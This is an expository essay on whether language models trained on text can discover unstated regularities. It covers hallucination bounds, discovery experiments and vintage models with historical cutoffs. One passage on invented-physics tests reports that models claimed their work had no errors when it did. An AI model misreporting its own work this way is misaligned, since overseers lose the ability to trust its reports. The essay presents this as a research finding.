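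The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of points it had not seen together. For all three models, almost every predicted turn was legal, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The models did much worse on a test of whether they allowed the same continuations for two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, as they should. The models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes scored 10% and 5%, and the random-walk model scored 50%.

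When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional random errors can't explain the result. The shortest-route model also handled detours poorly. When each step had a 1% chance of a random forced turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the chance was 50%.

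Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the rules of such a world if it is exactly right about which tokens can come next in every situation. A model that is only nearly right may not recover them. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and the only rule is that they can't use a full column. A model that has no information about the board and always gives every column an equal chance will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

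The random walks worked better because they included turns that a driver with a destination would avoid. Similarly, Othello models trained on random games recovered much more of the board's structure than those trained on championship games, although the smaller number of championship games may also have contributed. People write with purposes too, so their texts may leave out the situations that would best reveal a rule.

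### Observation and experiment

Millidge points out that underdetermination can leave the posterior spread over many possible causes of a text, even with perfect Bayesian inference. Scientists run experiments partly because changing one thing while controlling the others can rule out explanations that observation can't.

Suppose half the people in the port town take an evening tonic. Of those who take it, 80% sleep badly, compared with 20% of the others. The tonic may be ruining their sleep. But it may also have no effect. Perhaps half the town sleeps badly for other reasons, and 80% of the bad sleepers take the tonic in the hope of a cure, compared with 20% of the good sleepers. Both explanations give these shares:

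| | Sleeps badly | Sleeps well |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the tonic | 40% | 10% |
| Doesn't take it | 10% | 40% |

If the diaries record only who takes the tonic and who sleeps badly, any set of diaries is equally probable under both explanations. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many diaries there are. The preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues found in networks doesn't obviously favor one explanation over the other, since each takes three numbers to specify.

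Now suppose a physician tosses a coin to decide who takes the tonic. If it ruins sleep, 80% of those who take it will sleep badly and 20% of the others. If it has no effect, the figure will be 50% in both groups. When the tonic is to blame, each patient provides on average

0.8 log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

of evidence for that explanation. About 36 patients are enough to bring even odds to 1,000 to 1.

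A language model that reads the physician's report gets the same evidence without running the experiment. Using the right explanation lowers its loss on the recorded results by the same 0.28 bits per patient. But the physician must report that a coin flip determined who took the tonic, because the same results would not show which explanation is right if the patients had chosen for themselves. The physician must also report the results whatever they are. If journals print only trials in which a treatment had an effect, a model can learn to predict published results without learning how often treatments work.

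An unstated regularity is harder to test this way, because nobody designs a trial for a hypothesis nobody has considered. The evidence has to come from trials run for another purpose, or from accidents. During the cholera outbreak, for example, the town might have closed the first pump for repairs, so that households on its foul-smelling street drew water from the second. If cholera then fell on that street but not elsewhere, the water would become a much more likely cause than the smell. A model could learn this from the diaries if they recorded the closure, even if no diarist saw its importance.

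### When the best predictor is also the true law

The predictor with the lowest expected loss must match the true law's forecasts in the situations the data cover. It will also match them in new situations if the data include cases that distinguish the law from its rivals, or if the learner favors the law for another reason, such as simplicity. Even then, prediction can't distinguish between two theories that agree about every possible observation, such as Lorentz's aether theory and special relativity.

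Language models have one advantage over the orbit transformer here, because people have written about planets, tides, pendulums and cannonballs, and Newton's law applies to all of them. Suppose the law takes 2,000 bits to describe and a separate rule for each kind of motion takes 300. Leaving aside what it takes to apply the law, it is shorter than the separate rules combined once there are seven kinds of motion to explain. For orbits alone, a rule for ellipses is shorter.

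Real training can still miss a law that the best predictor would use. If the law and a set of local rules give different predictions in only one passage in a million, and the law saves 5 bits there, it saves an average of 0.000005 bits per passage. Learning common phrases better would probably lower the loss far more. The lead pipes would be easier to find if the diaries recorded people moving house, or a builder replacing the pipes in one street. Predicting from a list of headache rates by street would then lead to repeated errors that a rule about pipes would avoid.

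## How much unseen truth the training data can support

If the port town's diaries never mention anyone moving house or replacing their pipes, no amount of computing will supply that evidence. Information theory has a general form of this limit, the *data processing inequality*. Let W be a fact about the world, X the text that people wrote, and Y anything that a program produces from that text. Then

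I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Training a model and sampling from it are both ways of processing text. A model therefore can't hold more information about W than its text did, apart from anything its designers built in. Random starting weights and random sampling don't help, because they have no connection with W.

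Suppose the harbour had a 50% chance of freezing one winter, and the surviving papers would leave an ideal reader 75% sure of one answer or the other. The reader's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the papers carry 0.19 bits about the question. A model trained only on those papers can't be right more than 75% of the time on average, however large it is.

Much could still be discovered, because people may have extracted very little of the information in a text. The cholera diaries contained evidence about the two pumps before anyone compared them. A more extreme case is the product of two very large primes, which completely determines its factors. The usual measure of information ignores how much work an answer requires, so by that measure a person who has seen the product gains no information from learning the factors.

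### Readers with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for a reader who has limited computing time. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure such a reader can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that reader. The sum weighs the length of a theory against the log loss it saves, as in the earlier discussion of compression, but with a limit on how long the theory may take to apply. Adding up how far a network's loss at each training step exceeds its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

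Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Language models saw a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With one rule they learned to do so almost immediately, and with another they made no progress. With a third, their loss kept falling slowly throughout training. All three rules are equally short, and a model with unlimited computing power would run them. A model with limited computing power can instead learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide.

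Another experiment bears more closely on what a model can learn from human authors. Each example contained a table showing how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, with part of the table deleted, and then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. The program that produced the data had the full table, so it never had to estimate the missing probabilities. A model had to estimate them from the symbols so far to predict the sequence well, and the final losses indicate that the models learned to do this. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that prediction can require a skill the source of the text never used.

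Neither experiment violates the data processing inequality, because the travelling patterns follow from the rule and the sequence contained evidence of the missing probabilities. Epiplexity measures only how much structure a model learns, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be useless for a particular new task. They also prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, looks almost entirely random to any reasonably fast program and has almost no structure that such a program could learn.

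### Facts that appear once

Computation can't recover a fact that left no trace in the text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule determines what she ate, so a model that hasn't read about her lunch can't work it out. By contrast, a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no text says so.

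Kalai and Vempala estimate how many of these arbitrary facts the training data missed by counting *monofacts*, the facts that appear exactly once. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, and divide the number of monofacts by the number of documents. If 300 of 1,000 documents each contain a fact found in no other document, the monofact rate is 0.3. The chance that the next document from the same source contains a new fact is then about 30%. Statisticians call this chance the *missing mass*, and the method *Good–Turing estimation*.

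If we remove one of the 1,000 documents at random, its fact is absent from the other 999 only if it is a monofact, which happens 30% of the time. A new document is in almost the same position relative to the original 1,000, so the chance that its fact is absent from them is also about 30%.

A calibrated model makes statements about as often as its source does, at least on average across statements that it considers equally probable. It will therefore devote about 30% of its output to statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala add two assumptions: that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Almost all of the model's new statements will then be false. With high probability,

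hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − small terms

where a *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement. With a monofact rate of 0.3 and a calibration error of 0.05, at least about a quarter of the model's statements would be hallucinations, even though its training data contained no errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that hallucination rises roughly in line with the monofact rate. In some cases they halved hallucination by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated.

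The assumption about unseen statements almost rules out discovery. If falsehoods outnumber truths by a million to one and the data favour no unseen statement over another, any new statement the model makes has about a one-in-a-million chance of being true. This isn't evidence that models can't discover things, because Kalai and Vempala limited their theory to facts that can't be inferred from the training data, the fourth grade of absence. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow rules.

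Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how much depends on that assumption. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Their theory assumes that all the training data are true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. Giving up calibration would then prevent hallucination only if the model also stopped saying anything new, and more training data alone wouldn't solve the problem.

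Das and Srivastava also point out that this theory defines a fact as any statement the source of the documents has some chance of producing, with no separate notion of truth. If no diarist would ever have written that one pump was worse than the other, the theory counts that statement as a hallucination, even though it is true. Kalai and Vempala note that their results would still hold under a separate definition of truth. But the monofact rate would still estimate only how much the same writers might state that is missing from the training data, which may be very different from how much they have failed to notice.

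### A frontier between the known and the arbitrary

In science, unseen statements are rarely all equally plausible. A chemist who knows many compounds of iron and oxygen will find some untested formulas far more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides all possible statements into three groups. The first contains the statements in the training data. The second, the *frontier*, contains unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The third, the arbitrary group, contains all other unseen statements, and Kalai and Vempala's assumptions still apply there.

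A *discovery* is a true statement absent from the training data. Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier candidates that a model generates, weighted by how often it generates each one. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is then γ / (1 − γ). Since γ must lie between α and β,

α / (1 − α) ≤ discoveries / frontier hallucinations ≤ β / (1 − β)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the model makes between one and nine false statements on the frontier for each discovery. It can improve the ratio by choosing the more probable candidates, but the best expected ratio from this training data is one false statement per discovery. A higher β allows a better ratio, but the candidates are then closer to what people already know.

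Novelty alone therefore doesn't identify a discovery. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' outputs differed in meaning from everything in their pretraining data. Nonsense counts as highly novel on this measure, so for tasks with known answers they included only correct outputs.

### A ceiling and a floor

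The ratio doesn't determine how many discoveries to expect, because a model might rarely say anything new. Uzunoglu and colleagues use the monofact rate, μ, to estimate how often it will. They also need the calibration error, c, and the *leakage*, ρ, which is the share of the model's new statements that fall in the arbitrary group. Leaving out terms that become small with enough data and enough falsehoods, the expected share of output that consists of discoveries lies between

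floor = α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c)

ceiling = β × (μ + c)

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.3, the calibration error 0.05, α 0.1, β 0.5 and the leakage 0.5. The ceiling assumes that calibration error raises the share of new statements from 30% to its maximum of 35%, that all of them are on the frontier, and that each has the highest possible chance of being true, 0.5. Discoveries then make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of the output. The floor assumes that calibration error lowers the share of new statements to 25%, that half of those leak into the arbitrary group, and that only a tenth of the rest are true. Discoveries then make up 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25% of the output.

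The ceiling is 14 times the floor, so these bounds only loosely constrain how many discoveries a particular model will make. At the floor, someone would have to check an average of 20 new statements to find a true one. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. The bounds also assume that grouping statements by the probability the model gives them never puts a frontier candidate in the same group as a statement from the training data.

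Both bounds rise with the monofact rate, so Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that monofacts drive discovery, but this holds only if the other quantities stay the same. A register of lunches in which every entry is different has a monofact rate of 1, but it supports no discoveries if nothing makes one unrecorded lunch more plausible than another. The rate also depends on what counts as a single fact. In the cholera diaries, each household's illness is a separate fact that appears once, but cholera in a household that used the first pump appears 30 times, and the evidence about the pumps comes from that repetition.

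### New materials and edits to DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their prediction by fine-tuning two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the first task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some required properties, and the positions of the atoms in a crystal without their identities. It had to give the exact formula of the material. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The models' knowledge cutoffs were June and August 2024.

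In the second task, a model received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and the changes in activity that an edit should produce in three types of human cell. It had to identify the edit, including its position and the new bases. The test examples were drawn at random from a dataset released in October 2024, also after the models' knowledge cutoff.

The researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keeping the set size constant within each task. They trained each model in two stages, first on answers alone and then on answers with written reasoning. Claude Opus 5 wrote that reasoning with access to the correct answers. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the target.

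Discoveries increased with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models, whether the models had one attempt or 16. The table gives the share of new materials that gpt-oss-20b identified at least once in 16 attempts.

| Input | Monofact rate 0 | Monofact rate 0.5 | Monofact rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the atoms' positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without the atoms' positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

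The increase is real but modest. From a rate of 0 to 0.5, it is about the size of the measurement error, so most of the gain comes above 0.5. Even with no monofacts in its fine-tuning data, the model identified 21.3% of the materials, presumably by using its earlier training, the repeated examples and the clues in the prompt. Those clues included the crystal structure, which a chemist looking for an unknown material wouldn't have. The second row is therefore more informative about discovery, and it shows an equally large gain. These percentages can't confirm the values of the bounds, because they measure the share of problems solved in 16 attempts, while the bounds apply to the share of all output.

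The experiment also counted monofacts differently from the theory, which counts individual statements. In the materials task, a monofact was a *chemical system* (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) with only one training example. A DNA sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other training sequence. A high monofact rate therefore meant that the examples were spread thinly over many systems or sequences, and this variety might simply teach a model more chemistry or genetics.

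To test this explanation, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of chemical systems at 5,000, and varied the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation. But raising the rate also concentrated more examples in the remaining systems. Every system had two examples at a rate of 0, while at 0.4, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. Seeing some systems in more depth may have helped the model.

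### Discovery with and without more hallucination

According to the theory, a higher monofact rate should lead a model to make more new statements, and so to produce both more discoveries and more hallucinations. This happened when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same 2024 copy of the database as the training examples.

On the materials from 2025, however, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were new at every monofact rate. The number of new answers could hardly increase at higher rates, but a larger share of them were right. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of material, since the later ones contained a noticeably different mix of elements. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the main result doesn't depend on the mechanism in the theory. The models trained on more monofacts guessed better, which suggests that they had learned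 more general chemistry.

Training gpt-oss-20b on the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once removed the benefit, and its discovery rate stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose. The extra passes helped at low monofact rates, but a single pass worked best at high ones, where repetition had increased the calibration error most. This agrees with the theory and with Aitchison's argument that a single pass keeps a model from becoming too certain of its training examples. Letting the model write more reasoning raised the number of discoveries but did not change the trend.

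The benefit carried over only partly from one field to the other. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on both materials and DNA, it generally discovered more materials as the monofact rate of the DNA examples rose, though not at every step. At the highest rate, it did slightly better than a model trained on materials alone. A model trained only on DNA identified far fewer materials, and the monofact rate of its training data made no difference.

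Ordinary training text also mixes many fields, but most of it is prose. The examples in these experiments were structured scientific records that each gave a problem and its answer in a fixed form, and each discovery was the answer to another problem of the same kind. Someone had already decided that the elements and the properties belonged together. A model that learns from diaries has no such guide to which details to compare, and a regularity like the difference between the pumps is a pattern across the diaries rather than a missing record.

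## Tests against discoveries made after the training data ends

Researchers could test whether a model could have spotted the difference between the pumps by training it only on papers written before anyone knew of that difference, then comparing its answers with what physicians found later. To test for real discoveries in the same way, researchers fix a date, train or search only on earlier text, and score the result against later findings. Uzunoglu and colleagues scored their main materials and DNA experiments in roughly this way.

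Leakage or hindsight can spoil such a test. *Leakage* occurs when later text gets into the training data, for example in a footnote that a modern editor added to an old diary. *Hindsight* occurs when a researcher's knowledge of the answer shapes the questions. For example, asking the model to compare the two pumps supplies the 10 bits needed to pick that comparison out of 1,000.

Most language models are trained on web text up to a recent date, so restricting their searches to older papers doesn't stop them from recalling newer ones from training. In the tests of research ideas in *IdeaScientist* (2026), models could retrieve only papers published before January 1, 2026. The researchers also asked five models to describe ten later papers from their titles and found no reliable recall, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the papers were absent from the training data.

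Training separate models on dated text is safer. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes 13 models of scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained only on documents produced by the end of that year. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built from later text might have a single token for a word that was not yet common, which would hint that the word was going to matter.

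### Predictions from scientific papers

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers that did not mention each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, keeps platelets from clumping and helps blood vessels relax. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump and vessels that constrict too easily. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help them. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the condition, but not in those whose condition was caused by another disease.

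Published papers can therefore contain good evidence for a treatment that none of them suggests. But Swanson made the connection himself, so his success doesn't show that a program could have. Developers often tested later search programs on the same link, which is a weak test because they knew the answer and could adjust a program until it found it.

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues ran a broader test in 2019. They trained *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on about 3.3 million abstracts, mainly from materials science. Training adjusts each word's numbers to help predict the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. The researchers then ranked materials by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that can turn heat into electricity.

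For the historical test, they repeated the ranking with 18 cutoff years between 2001 and 2018 and took the top 50 materials that no earlier abstract had linked to thermoelectrics. On average, these were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. One of the best thermoelectrics known today, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have ranked in the top five several years before it was first reported in 2012.

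This is fairly direct evidence that prediction can reveal unstated regularities, since the training resembled next-token prediction and the links did not appear in any abstract. However, the score was based on which materials researchers later studied, so the embeddings may partly reflect what thermoelectrics researchers tend to try next. Quantum-mechanical calculations offer some reassurance, since they predicted better average thermoelectric performance for the ten highest-ranked materials than for known thermoelectrics.

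The main set of BrainBench, a 2024 test, has 200 pairs of neuroscience abstracts from 2023. One abstract in each pair is real, and the other is a copy that an expert altered to report a different but plausible result. Language models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The version with the lower log loss counted as the model's choice, so the test directly measures how well next-token prediction distinguishes true results from false ones.

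The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, which suggests they used the background and methods, not just odd wording in the altered versions. A check found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. In a follow-up, a model with only 124 million parameters, trained on neuroscience papers, did about as well as the human experts. Patterns in a field's literature may therefore be enough for this task.

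Success on BrainBench requires much less than a discovery, though. Someone had already thought of the question, designed the experiment and narrowed the outcome to two possibilities. Choosing between two results provides at most one bit of information. The models' accuracy of 81.4% corresponds to about 0.31 bits per pair, compared with about 0.05 bits for the neuroscientists.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether a system could find research questions. The system searched pre-2021 papers on the atmospheres of distant planets for claims that were in tension or depended on a single dataset, and produced ten questions. Papers from 2021 to 2026 answered two and partly addressed seven, and one was still open. One of the ten was whether a planet's surprisingly low level of water was real or came from the method of analysis. Later studies found a normal level.

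Hindsight may have contributed to the impressive result on water. A human reviewer rewrote three questions, one of them to suit the historical test. Another question is whether observations from the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch, although the telescope was launched almost a year after the cutoff. Mao also doesn't report how many randomly chosen questions the later papers would have addressed, and with 1,891 papers on a narrow subject, the number could be high.

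### Relativity as a test

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, as Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in the Chinese science newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI. The experiment would also test Zahavy's argument that a language model can't make the jump to such a theory.

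A 1911 cutoff is too late for that purpose, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. The training data could therefore include the step that Zahavy considers hardest, leaving the model to supply only the mathematics that followed. A 1906 cutoff would test the jump better.

In May 2026, five researchers proposed a more formal procedure, the Einstein Test. Developers submit their system's design and training methods before a committee chooses a historical breakthrough, so they can't adjust the system to suit the discovery. The committee prepares a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were facing, taking care not to point to the details that later proved crucial. The system passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent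 to the historical one or better.

The system can also ask for experiments, and a team supplies the results if scientists of the time had them or could have obtained them. This removes one obstacle faced by a model that only reads, but it also means a success would show less about what can be discovered from text alone. The proposal leaves the time limit and the required number of breakthroughs to be decided later. Keeping later knowledge out of the dataset would be a significant challenge, according to the proposal.

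Another approach takes less compute because it uses ordinary models. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise landmark discoveries by rewriting them as puzzles without the field's usual terms. This makes it harder for a model to recite the answer, but one that has read about the discovery might still recognise it.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

A *historical-cutoff model*, often called a vintage model, is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen past date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest such model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

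Talkie's log loss was measured on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events to see how well it anticipated the future. The loss rose for events after the cutoff, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise for their own model, TypewriterLM, and for other models with historical cutoffs. The loss of a modern model stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

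These curves are hard to interpret as a measure of foresight. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports the same kind of test on a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. The model's loss began to rise before the cutoff, because the chronicles of the two decades before 1840 were compiled only later. Loss also rose for models of older text without the 1840 cutoff. The curve therefore depends partly on how much training text a model had about each period. Comparing real events with equally plausible invented ones, as BrainBench does with research results, would measure foresight better.

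Asking talkie about the future reveals little. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although its answers also included a warning about tensions between China and Japan. It predicted that 2026 would be a world of railways and steamships. Yet Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War from leaked text. It evidently gave the answer a writer of 1930 might have given, even though some of its training data contradicted that answer. This is the behaviour to expect if Millidge's argument is right.

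A separate test measured whether talkie and smaller models trained on the same kind of text could learn to program from examples in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt showed a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations in a language that didn't exist in 1930, but it is far from inventing a programming language.

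Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. As of mid-September, their page still listed the release as a plan.

### How later knowledge gets in

Old books can contain newer text. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. Library records can also give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way some records date journal volumes by the year the journal began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore carry a nineteenth-century date.

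Even transcribing old pages can corrupt the training data. Conventional software makes so many errors that models trained on its output learn only about 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every word of an answer in their tuning data had to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

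They also tested how many events several models could recall from before and after their cutoffs. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers with the correct year and some other correct information, while the higher figure doesn't require the year. The last column gives the untuned models' scores on the harder part of a grade-school science test, where guessing would score about 25%.

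| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% | 23.9% |

A low leakage rate means little if the model also recalls few events from before its cutoff. Talkie recalled about half of the earlier events on the looser count, so its 0.9% recall of later events suggests that leaks were rare. But 0.9% of the 1,025 later events is about nine, and a single leaked passage about curved space could spoil a test on relativity.

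### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 for a project called Machina Mirabilis. He wanted to see whether the model could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. His prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating lift.

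According to Zhang Jiaxin's summary of a report in *Nature*, the model's answer to a question about the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

The answer about pulses may not have been new. In the late 1890s, the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses, and older books described Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Applying such an idea to the photoelectric effect would still be useful, but it would be a smaller step than inventing the idea.

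Before tuning, the model favored classical concepts over the ones physicists later adopted, as expected of a model trained to predict nineteenth-century writing. Its answers after tuning are harder to assess. Luo and colleagues note that the tuning data included answers a modern language model had written freely, which could have carried later ideas into GPT-1900. A modern model also graded the physics answers. Because its training data covers quantum theory, it may read more into a vague remark about pulses than a physicist of 1900 would have.

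The thought experiment about the lift clearly relies on hindsight. It contains much of the equivalence principle, so a model that then connected acceleration with gravity would have had help with the most original step. Hla is cautious about what the experiment shows, and these problems justify that caution.

### Laws that no text describes

Tests can also avoid leakage by using invented physics, which no one has written about. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ten to twelve everyday observations from a world with unfamiliar laws. Each model had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate them precisely, use them to predict what would happen in new situations, and then review its own work for errors.

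In the first world, an object's speed is proportional to the force on it, so a block reaches full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, which textbooks usually present as a mistake. In the third, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. A weight on a spring that starts swinging 10 cm therefore swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

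Each model had five attempts at each world. An attempt counted as a success only if the rules, the restatement and every prediction were right, and in the first two worlds the rules also had to be well organised. The models succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and in none in the third.

Results on the individual steps are more encouraging. In the first world, Claude and GPT-5.5 found adequate rules in all ten of their attempts, and GPT-5.5 failed three times only because its rules were redundant or poorly organised. Gemini found the rules once and otherwise reverted to Newton's law, in which force produces acceleration. In the third world, the models predicted the direction of every change correctly but got the size wrong in 23 of 60 numerical predictions, typically because they reverted to formulas from real physics. The scoring was also harsh, since using a banned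 word such as "friction" counted as an error even in a sentence denying that there was any.

The models had all the evidence in the prompt, so this tests inference from a prompt rather than knowledge stored in the weights during training. But it shows how knowledge from human writing can interfere with that inference. A Bayesian learner familiar with real physics would also start out strongly favouring Newton's law, but seeing a block reach full speed instantly should greatly reduce its confidence in that law. The models were also poor at noticing their mistakes. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an error, they claimed in their final review that there was none.

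Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Vafa on the orbit experiments, thinks AI models can't yet infer general laws from sparse data. But he regards the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan would judge AI scientists by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by how well they predict.

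### How much a small model's failure can show

GPT-1900 scored no better than guessing on the harder grade-school science questions. The modern wording accounts for some of this, since rewriting a different test in an older style raised the model's score on that test from 32.3% to 36.0%. Even so, a model this weak could fail to discover relativity whether or not the texts of 1900 contained enough evidence for it.

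Suppose there is a 50% chance that the training data contained the evidence for a theory, and that a small model would find the theory 1% of the time with that evidence and never without it. If the model fails, the probability that the evidence was there falls to about 49.7%. If a much more capable model would find the theory 80% of the time with the evidence, its failure would lower the probability to about 17%.

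Leakage similarly limits what a success can show. If there is a 1% chance that a leak gives the model the answer, the small model is only about twice as likely to succeed if the evidence was in the training data as if it was not. The more capable model is about 80 times as likely. But Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get worse as these models grow, and a larger model also has more capacity to remember a single passage that gives away the answer.

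A modern model of the same size and design makes a failure easier to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained one alongside talkie, with the same amount of computation, and found that the two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. If the modern model can't use relativity to solve a problem even after reading about it, talkie's failure to discover the theory is weak evidence about the texts of 1930 or next-token prediction. If the modern model can, size alone doesn't explain talkie's failure, which could come from the old texts, their poor transcription or the training method. Testing several model sizes on cleaner text would help separate these explanations.

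## How much of an AI discovery is owed to training on text

A modern system's success can be as hard to interpret as talkie's failure. In 2026, AI companies announced hundreds of mathematical results that nobody had published before, but their systems involved much more than next-token training. People usually chose the problems, and developers also used reinforcement learning, let the models reason in writing for hours, and checked many of the answers with other programs.

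The contributions of training on text and reinforcement learning can be compared by how much each raises the probability of getting the right answer in one attempt. Suppose a random string of symbols has a probability of 2^−5,000 of being a certain proof. A base model might raise this to 2^−20, about one in a million, and reinforcement learning might then raise it to 2^−3, or one in eight. Measured in bits, or doublings of the probability, training on text contributed 4,980 and reinforcement learning only 17. But without those 17 bits, finding the proof would take about a million attempts instead of eight. If a program can check a million attempts with little compute, search can replace reinforcement learning.

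### Sampling a base model many times

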